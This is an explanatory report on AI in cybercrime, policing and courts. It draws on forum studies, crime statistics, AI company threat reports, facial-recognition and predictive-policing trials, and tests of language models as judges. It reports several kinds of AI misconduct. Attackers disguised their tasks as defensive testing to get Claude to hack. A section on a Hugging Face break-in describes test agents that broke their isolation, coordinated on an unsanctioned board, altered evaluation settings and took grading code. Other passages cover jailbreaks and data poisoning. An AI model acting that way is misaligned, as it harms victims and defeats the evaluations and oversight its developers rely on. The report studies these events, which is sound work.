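Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, set out two scenarios for AI in cybercrime and looked for signs of each on underground forums.

In the more dramatic scenario, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (named after a Japanese animated series), someone buys a set of AI agents that does most of a crime gang's work, then collects the income. The business would still need a few people, because the tools would break and the police and technology companies would fight back. Buyers would also compete fiercely for the same hacked computers and victims.

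In "vibercrime", AI helps much less. Skilled criminals save some time, a few more beginners join in with badly made products, and the business changes little. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for a program in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code.

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related words in a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. These threads are discussions rather than recorded crimes, and some may not be about AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and one matching post was enough to include a thread. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

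They found AI mostly in trades that were already automated and earned little from each victim or click. The main ones were social media bots, romance scams and websites filled with worthless text to rank higher on Google and earn advertising money. One user explained how to produce hundreds of web pages by copying a directory of local doctors and having a model turn each entry into sentences. Other schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

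AI has also damaged some of these trades. Owners of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance scammers believed that lonely people were turning to chatbots and that remaining targets had grown suspicious of anything automated. Some advised one another to find a real woman, advertise her as real and charge more. The scammers' account resembles the overfishing that Herley and Florêncio described in phishing, but it doesn't show that the public is losing less.

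Beginners got little help from AI because they couldn't spot or repair its mistakes. They also had less need of it because the forums already offer ready-made scripts to people who can't program. Experienced users saved time on routine code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new security flaw. Products sold as criminal chatbots attracted a lot of excitement but very few reports of success. When the apparent makers of one left the market, they wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

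Safeguards on mainstream models worked better than critics might expect. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks for models that run on the user's own computer last indefinitely, but users found those models slower and much less useful. A determined criminal can tolerate these problems, but it is much harder to build a large business on a tool that stops working every few days.

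A later sample, which extends to 10 July 2026, contains 175,290 threads, of which the researchers analysed 575 closely. It shows that forum users began to adopt Anthropic's Claude widely for coding in January 2026, as the legitimate software industry was doing. They used it mainly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. They also used agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Many users announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

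States and most professional groups talk in private, so their discussions don't appear on these open forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it on the forums, and they found no such market. That argument is weaker now that anyone can subscribe to a capable agent, because the market may be missing simply because nobody needs it. They report that users who asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces were generally told to use legitimate companies' agents instead.

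### What the police and the FBI count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints labelled "AI related", with losses of $893 million. In all, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |
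| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fraudulent business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It could therefore include someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading robot" even if the fraudster used no AI, and it would exclude someone who spends weeks chatting to a bot and takes it for a person.

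The true figure could be much lower or higher than $893 million. If AI played no part in half of the labelled losses and victims recognised it in every other case where it was used, AI's share of losses would be about 2 per cent. If every labelled case was genuine but victims recognised only a tenth of AI-assisted losses, the share would be 43 per cent. The FBI didn't use the label in earlier years, so the data can't yet show a trend.

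Victims reported AI involvement in $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap could also mean that most of these frauds used no AI. The bureau attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion, largely to criminal organisations in South-East Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Those organisations already have cheap labour, so they have less reason to automate.

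AI-related complaints involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the type of crime, because investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the averages are about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. Even this proportionally smaller gap may have nothing to do with AI, since people who lose more may describe the fraud in more detail.

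Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble are among the best-known uses of AI in crime. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, about 0.02 per cent of all reported losses. The figure of zero for AI-enabled ransomware is less informative, because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and repairs, and a company with locked computers can't easily tell whether the attackers used AI to help write the code.

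The British National Crime Agency's assessment *Online Harms* gives no count of frauds or hacks that used AI. The agency infers AI's role from what its officers and partners see. It judges that AI translation and better scripts make fraud harder to recognise, that automated emails help fraudsters get past filters, and that AI-written malware is improving in small steps.

The agency's only count of AI-made material concerns child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025 and placed 65 per cent of them in the most severe legal category. Analysts can count these videos because the AI output is itself illegal, but they can rarely tell from a fraudulent email who or what wrote it.

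Reports of fraud to the British authorities peaked in July and October 2025, then fell back to their level at the start of the year. The National Crime Agency found no evidence of a substantial change in the overall threat. This counts against a sudden surge in AI fraud in Britain that year, although fraudsters could have replaced human writers with AI without committing more frauds. Some kinds of fraud did increase, including the use of stolen card details online or by phone, which rose by 22 per cent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, to 1.66 million cases. The agency links these cases to stolen data bought from online marketplaces.

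Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (June 2026) covers 731 networks, 51 of them involved in online fraud. Europol lists AI, encrypted messaging and online platforms among the tools that help networks grow, but it infers AI's role and does not count the networks that use it. Most of the networks that operate online are new to the list. Europol acknowledges that this may reflect a greater threat, more attention from national police forces, or both.

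One case from the same assessment shows how much labour a large fraud can still require. A network that police broke up in 2026 ran call centres in Albania with about 450 employees, including team leaders and managers. The staff persuaded people across Europe to put money into fake investments, causing losses of at least €50 million. To run a fraud of that size, the few people in the rented flat would need agents that could replace nearly all of those employees.

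Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that some fraudsters use voice bots to call large numbers of people and pass the promising ones to human operators, who then spend less time on people unwilling to listen. They also use AI models to write scripts for the operators and help with code. Europol describes agents that can plan and carry out crimes by themselves as still "a developing driver for crime". It expects these agents to raise the threat from fraud to unprecedented levels, but gives no date or probability.

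Hardware can also enable fraud on a large scale. In October 2025, police arrested members of a Latvian network that used about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards to rent out phone numbers from over 80 countries. Its customers had opened more than 49 million online accounts. AI could write messages for all those accounts, but somebody still had to buy and transport the SIM cards, which gave police something to intercept.

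The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) concluded that AI-enabled crime was accelerating and called for a dedicated taskforce within the National Crime Agency. Such a judgment can reveal a change before it appears in complaint figures, but it depends on the cases that investigators and other specialists happen to see.

The most alarming account is *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Janus, 2026), an essay published in May by UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Janus, a researcher at a company that secures AI systems, writes that sophisticated attacks are becoming available to almost anyone, even people with no skills. The forum users who couldn't get their AI-written programs to work are evidence against this claim.

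Janus relies on individual cases. An employee in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues, while staff at the advertising company WPP recognized a similar call as fraudulent. These cases show that such calls can succeed or fail, but not how often they do either.

The essay also presents PromptLock as a recent discovery. This program has a language model write its ransomware code as it runs. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025, and researchers at New York University then identified it as their own prototype, built to demonstrate what AI could do.

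### What AI companies report

An AI company can read what a criminal typed and what the model did in response, which police and forum researchers normally cannot. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into the networks, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

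In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI model, Claude, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had told Claude that it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only a few important decisions in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

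If those percentages measure human time saved, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets (1 ÷ 0.2 and 1 ÷ 0.1). The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

Sceptics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the attack or check the account. Hughes and colleagues point out that Claude was coordinating ordinary open-source hacking tools, and they cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. These are good reasons to doubt that AI had made the attackers more skilful. They matter less for the scale of attacks, because AI can let attackers try many more targets without better tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks on known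 weaknesses, which fits this pattern.

Anthropic has mixed motives for publishing cases of criminals using Claude. The cases make the company look vigilant and its model look powerful, but they also reveal that its safeguards failed. The more serious limitation is that nobody outside the company can tell how typical the cases are. Anthropic can't see criminals who run an open model on their own computers, and it may miss some who use Claude.

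### Why forums and companies give different pictures

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different people. The espionage group would have had no reason to ask for advice on a public forum. The forum study and the espionage report also agree that AI helps people who already know what they are doing. A professional group can give an agent good tools, recognise when it has invented a password, and sell or use what it steals, whereas a beginner with the same agent may not get past the first error.

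Companies also publish their most striking cases, while forum researchers try to describe what is typical. Suppose one forum thread in 1,000 described an attack run by agents. A random sample of 300 threads would miss all of them 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). Someone who read 20,000 threads would expect to find about 20, so the forum study is good evidence that such attacks were not a common topic, though it couldn't detect attacks that nobody mentioned.

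In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a seller who seemed unable to write working ransomware without Claude, yet sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. This is compatible with the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which found no serious malware on sale that had a language model built into it, because a seller has little reason to tell buyers that a chatbot wrote the product. Anthropic could see the seller's requests for code, which a researcher reading the advertisement could not. Forum evidence may therefore understate how much AI helps beginners, though one seller isn't enough to show by how much.

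The records also describe different kinds of success. Anthropic counted the organisations that its customer attacked and the share of the work that Claude did. Forum users care about income, and many earned none from the programs they finished. A gang may break into five times as many companies but earn little more if most refuse to pay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No criminal had ordered the attack. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

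OpenAI said that five agents, building on the work of other agents, also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

Compared with the forum posts, this is much stronger evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale in harmful acts nobody requested. It is weaker evidence for criminal networks run entirely by AI, which Europol has raised as a possibility, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and was supplying their computing power. An independent criminal network would have to pay for its own computing, which means finding victims, collecting money and hiding it from banks and the police.

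Ordinary crime records are also badly suited to detecting such incidents. The agents had no reason to discuss their plans on a criminal forum, and the FBI receives a complaint only if a victim notices the harm and reports it. The public knows about the agents' message board and their apparent motive because investigators could examine what the agents had done. If agents running on rented computers did something similar, the victim might see only an ordinary hack and assume a person was behind it.

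California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The claim concerns what the company should have expected and prevented, so it doesn't depend on finding a guilty mind among the agents. Other developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a similar attack, especially since OpenAI called this one a "warning shot".

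## Field studies of AI in policing

Near-total enforcement would require a police force to notice nearly every offence, identify the offender and prepare a case, all with limited staff. Police forces have tried AI at each of these steps, and some have let researchers measure the results.

### Predicting crime by place

Place-based prediction software uses the type, time and address of past crimes in a force's records to score every small area of a city by its predicted risk of crime during the coming shift. Officers receive a map of the highest-scoring areas and patrol them when they aren't answering calls.

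One well-tested version adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. It calculates the expected number of crimes per day in an area as

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual rate, t is today's date and tᵢ is the date of each past crime. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. Suppose an area usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the expected rate rises to 0.05 a day (0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1). A week later it has fallen to about 0.035.

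Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested predictive policing software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly given a patrol map made by either the software or a crime analyst, and they didn't know which. Patrols that followed the software's maps reduced burglary, car theft and theft from cars by an average of 7.4 per cent, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports the reduction as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels. Patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

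The research team later said the software prevented twice as much crime as the analysts did. If so, using it instead of an analyst's map prevented about two more crimes a week. Random assignment makes this strong evidence, although two members of the team had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020.

PredPol, renamed Geolitica, did much worse in The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). The news outlet compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. It left out predicted areas that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. Only 0.6 per cent of the robbery and serious assault predictions and 0.1 per cent of the burglary predictions matched a reported crime. The software anticipated 34 of the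 336 reported crimes of the types it covered.

The Markup called the software's predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 470 areas of the size used in the analysis. With 139 robberies and assaults in 297 days, a random guess at an area and a 12-hour shift would be right about once in 2,000 tries, while the software was right about once in 180. Its burglary predictions were only about twice as good as random ones. A fairer test would compare the software with an officer who knows the town, much as the Los Angeles trial compared software with analysts.

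Plainfield's officials said they had paid for the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. According to records, officers were in a predicted area at the predicted time on only 129 occasions, which the officials called coincidences.

Predictions can also create the evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but one gets 60 patrols a month and the other 40, and each patrol records one offence. Police will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. If software divides the next month's patrols in proportion to recorded offences, the imbalance persists. If it sends extra patrols to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime, the imbalance grows every month.

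Lum and Isaac (2016) showed this danger in *To Predict and Serve?* by running PredPol's published method on drug records from Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The feedback loop is weaker for burglary, because victims report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. In the Los Angeles trial, officers made more arrests in the predicted areas, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain.

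### Predicting crime by person

Person-based prediction assigns risk scores to individuals instead of areas, usually based on arrest records and known associates. Courts use related scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2013, Chicago police listed the 426 people an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, largely because police had arrested them alongside people who were later murdered.

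*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police list of people predicted to be at high risk of gun violence, with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list had no detectable effect on the city's murder rate, and almost none of the people murdered over the following year had been on it.

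Local commanders received little guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues suspected that some officers used the list to look for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the extra arrests. The study didn't randomly assign people to the list, so hidden differences between the groups could also have contributed. Chicago abandoned the list in 2019.

### Live facial recognition

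Police forces have expanded their use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of people walking past. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar it is to each picture on a watchlist. If the best match scores above a threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person.

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people walking past are wanted. Suppose 1,000,000 people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90 per cent of those 100, it produces 90 true alerts. If it also wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it produces about 1,000 false alerts, so more than nine in ten alerts are wrong.

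British police guidance suggests a false-match rate below 0.1 per cent in most operations. Achieving that rate depends heavily on the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows for one product. The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who walked through crowds at real police deployments. The table applies the laboratory's rates for a watchlist of 18,000 pictures to the million people in the example.

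| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 1,200 | 7% |
| 50 | 92 | 520 | 15% |
| 55 | 89 | 170 | 34% |
| 60 | 87 | 50 | 64% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes nearly all the false alerts and misses only seven more wanted people. The false-alert rates are rough at the higher thresholds because the test produced very few false matches there.

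Cutting the watchlist to 1,800 pictures would reduce false alerts by a factor of ten, because there would be fewer faces to mistake each passer-by for. But if police removed pictures at random, they would also lose nine-tenths of the wanted people, and the share of true alerts would stay about the same. A shorter list raises that share only if police keep the people most likely to pass the camera.

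London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that this led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. At that rate, the million people in the example would produce about three false alerts instead of 1,000. The Met uses a different product from the one in the table, and typically sets its threshold above the minimum at which the National Physical Laboratory found the Met's product accurate and balanced. False alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts in 2020, when there were only a handful of alerts, to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

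These figures leave out the wanted people the cameras missed. The laboratory could count misses because it knew when each volunteer had walked past, but nobody knows when wanted people walk past the cameras on a London street. A force that sets a very high threshold will therefore report few errors even if many wanted people walk by unnoticed.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time if half of them were, but only about 0.2 per cent of the time if 30 per cent were. A watchlist with many Black faces could also cause such an imbalance without any fault in the software.

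In the laboratory's test of the other product, the differences were too small to measure reliably at a threshold of 55. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the expected false-match rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well above the guidance's figure of 1 in 1,000. The data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

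### What the cameras add to policing

A correct facial recognition match doesn't always lead to an arrest. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology, counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped but took no action against. She presents these stops as harmful to innocent Londoners. The Met reports only 12 false alerts for the year, so the software probably recognised nearly all of the 925 correctly. Watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and some of the stops may have shown that these people were complying with their conditions.

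Two trials of live facial recognition in London scanned about the same number of people but led to very different numbers of arrests. The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, for six months from October 2025. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The cameras produced one false alert, and officers let that person go after a brief conversation. The British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces at railway stations for about £320,000. That trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Perhaps few people on the railway watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the cameras missed them. A force can't assume that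 results from one site will carry over to another.

The Met also reports that crime in the Croydon area was 10.5 per cent lower during the pilot than a year before. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the Met gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras. It chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls without intervention.

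Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial of facial recognition in October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. They put the error rate at 0.00065 per cent, but Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. The police rate is a share of all faces scanned, so it measures the risk to somebody walking past. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. Alerts also led police to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people who needed a welfare check. If neither group overlaps with the other or with the people arrested, about 3 per cent of the alerts were wrong.

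Facial recognition finds people the police already want. It doesn't detect new offences, such as a burglary or a cyclist running a red light, so it supplies only part of what total enforcement would need. It also depends on officers. The Met switched on its Croydon cameras only when officers were nearby to respond. As a result, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or 2 per cent of the time, judging by their rate of one arrest every 35 minutes.

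Police can also search for a face after a crime by comparing a picture from the scene with a database. This carries a greater risk of wrongful arrest, since the picture may be poor and the best match among millions may only be a lookalike. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving licence photo to blurry video from a shop. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone.

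### Reports, cameras and drones

If AI found many more offenders, officers would need time to process them. Companies sell software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, and they promise large time savings. *No Man's Hand: Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, in which the software did not make report writing faster. An analysis of more than 6,000 reports over a full year also found no time saving.

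Newer models may need fewer corrections, but officers still have to read each draft, add what the microphone missed and take responsibility for the text. The trial measured time, not quality, so it doesn't show whether the software made reports better or worse. Since January 2026, California law has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft, which lets a defence lawyer check what the officer changed.

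The Met plans to use AI to analyse CCTV footage and will put fixed facial recognition cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). It is also extending its use of drones, as AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports. In a programme announced in October 2025, drones send live video to officers on their way to an incident. At the time, the Met said it had no plans to add facial recognition to the drones.

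Studies of ordinary CCTV give a rough idea of what AI analysis might achieve. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with areas without. The effect was larger where staff actively watched the screens. AI could in principle watch every screen continuously, so it might extend that larger effect to cameras that nobody monitors today. However, a 13 per cent reduction is far from total enforcement, and faster detection helps only if someone can respond.

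AI tools in British criminal justice cover only part of the process. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* (Lawal and Jones) describes a mapping exercise, presented in March 2025, that divided the process into eight stages, from community policing to release and probation. Most of the tools were in the first three stages, which end with investigation, and few were in prosecution or sentencing. A force that used AI to catch ten times as many offenders would therefore pass the extra cases to prosecutors and courts that still worked mostly by hand.

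### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has restricted both person-based prediction and live facial recognition. Police may not use AI to predict, based solely on a person's profile or an assessment of their personality traits, whether they will commit a crime. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves room for a force with a list like Chicago's to argue that arrest records are verifiable facts and that an officer makes the final decision. Place-based prediction generally falls outside the ban because it scores areas.

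The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and the country must have passed a law allowing it. Garbett reports that the Met's most common arrests with the technology are for theft and related offences. Ordinary theft isn't on the EU's list, so EU police couldn't use live cameras to look for most of these suspects.

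Britain has no law specific to live facial recognition, and police rely on general laws on data protection, equality and human rights. Officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes in 2024 after a false match, and he and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police in the High Court. The court ruled that the force's policy complied with human rights law, according to the Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

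In a January 2026 white paper, the government promised a dedicated legal framework and 40 more facial recognition vans for town centres in England and Wales. If Parliament copied the EU's list of serious crimes, police could use the vans to look for far fewer people than the Met looks for now. If it wrote the Met's current policy into law, the main limits on the vans' use would be how many officers were available to respond to alerts and whom each force decided to put on its watchlist.

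## Tests and records of AI in courts

When police catch more offenders, more cases go to court, but judges can decide only a limited number. Researchers have tested whether AI could decide some cases by giving language models the same cases as human judges under controlled conditions.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Most of the material came from a real trial at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior commander had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that the help was aimed specifically at the crimes.

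Spamann and Klöhn gave participants a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful person who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal. They considered the defendant's character irrelevant to the legal question.

The table gives the share of convictions that each group upheld, worked out from the differences Posner and Saran report.

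| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent undermines the conviction | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant. They also upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, though this may be chance because the group was so small. GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did, but it upheld three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent undermined. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to uphold convictions, as appeal courts usually do.

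Researchers tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a human judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they asked it to assess the trial as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. The role in the prompt therefore mattered, as it did in the simulated nuclear crises.

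### A car accident in two states

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case, taken from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A driver crashes and badly injures a friend. A court values the friend's pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps the amount the friend can collect for these at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

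Klerman and Spamann told some judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where the firm rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also swapped the two states and made either the driver or the friend more likeable, which produced eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

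| Law of the court | GPT-5 followed it | Judges followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 |
| Total | 200 of 200 (100%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |

Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The judges' score of 52 per cent may understate how often they followed the law, because 26 of their 29 departures came under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has a single right answer, because it lets a court weigh other links to a state. If every South Dakota decision counted as lawful, the judges would have scored 95 per cent (58 of 61).

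That would be too generous. In 14 of the 26 decisions, the judge wrongly treated the driver and the friend as living in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident. If only those 14 and the three departures in Wyoming count as errors, the judges were right 72 per cent of the time. They had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, but under Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law they should have applied it in 46 per cent. Some may have been avoiding a result they thought unjust. Two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap cited an exception for public policy. The sample is too small to establish that dislike of the cap explains the difference.

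Newer models did much better than older ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it applied the law of the shared home state even in Wyoming. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and two other models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where examiners expected more than 90 per cent. Judges found contradictions and invented provisions in the judgment written by Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the other two models. These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but writing a full judgment is a harder test than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law.

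### Rewording the question

Jonathan Choi reached a less favourable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi had five legal questions each reworded 2,000 times. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), the models' answers changed with the wording, in ways that depended on the model, its training and the method used to extract an answer from its output.

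Suppose a model decides for the insurer on 70 per cent of the possible wordings of a claim. Two policyholders with identical claims but different wordings would get different results 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A policyholder who privately tried ten unrelated wordings on the same model would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that won (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Litigants would have a motive to do this, and they would have the opportunity because they write much of what a judge reads.

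They might also try to influence the model through its training data. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *can chatgpt replace judges* cited work by Google researchers suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact there.

Posner and Saran responded to the criticism about wording by changing GPT-5's instructions, including telling it that it was in an experiment, and it still followed the law every time. One new set of instructions is a much weaker test than Choi's 2,000 rewordings, but the two findings could both be right. Choi's questions extended an earlier study of how models interpret contracts, where a dispute can depend on whether "flood" covers a burst pipe, while Wyoming's rule leaves little to interpret. A model may apply clear law consistently but become erratic when the law is unclear, which is when people are most likely to go to court.

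Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Choi's criticism and offers a product as the solution. Kieffaber and colleagues built Arbitrus, which sorts cases into categories, and report that it gave the same answer to every rewording in a smaller version of the test. Consistency alone is weak evidence that a system judges well, because a program that always ruled for the defendant would also pass.

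Results on sentencing call for similar caution. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark and found that every model deviated less from it than the judges did. If five judges give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, their average sentence is 24 months and they deviate from it by an average of 7.2 months. A model that gives 28 months deviates by only 4, so it scores better than the judges. Using such a model would make sentences more equal, but if the judges as a group are too harsh, the model will be too.

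### Whether following the law makes a good judge

Posner is wary of GPT-5's perfect score. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Law students, like the models, had followed the law more closely than judges did.

The comparison proves less than it seems to. Students' lack of experience with clients, juries and settlements doesn't make it a mistake to apply a precedent. It also isn't obvious that the judges showed wisdom in going easier on a remorseful defendant, since the question was whether the defendant had committed the crime.

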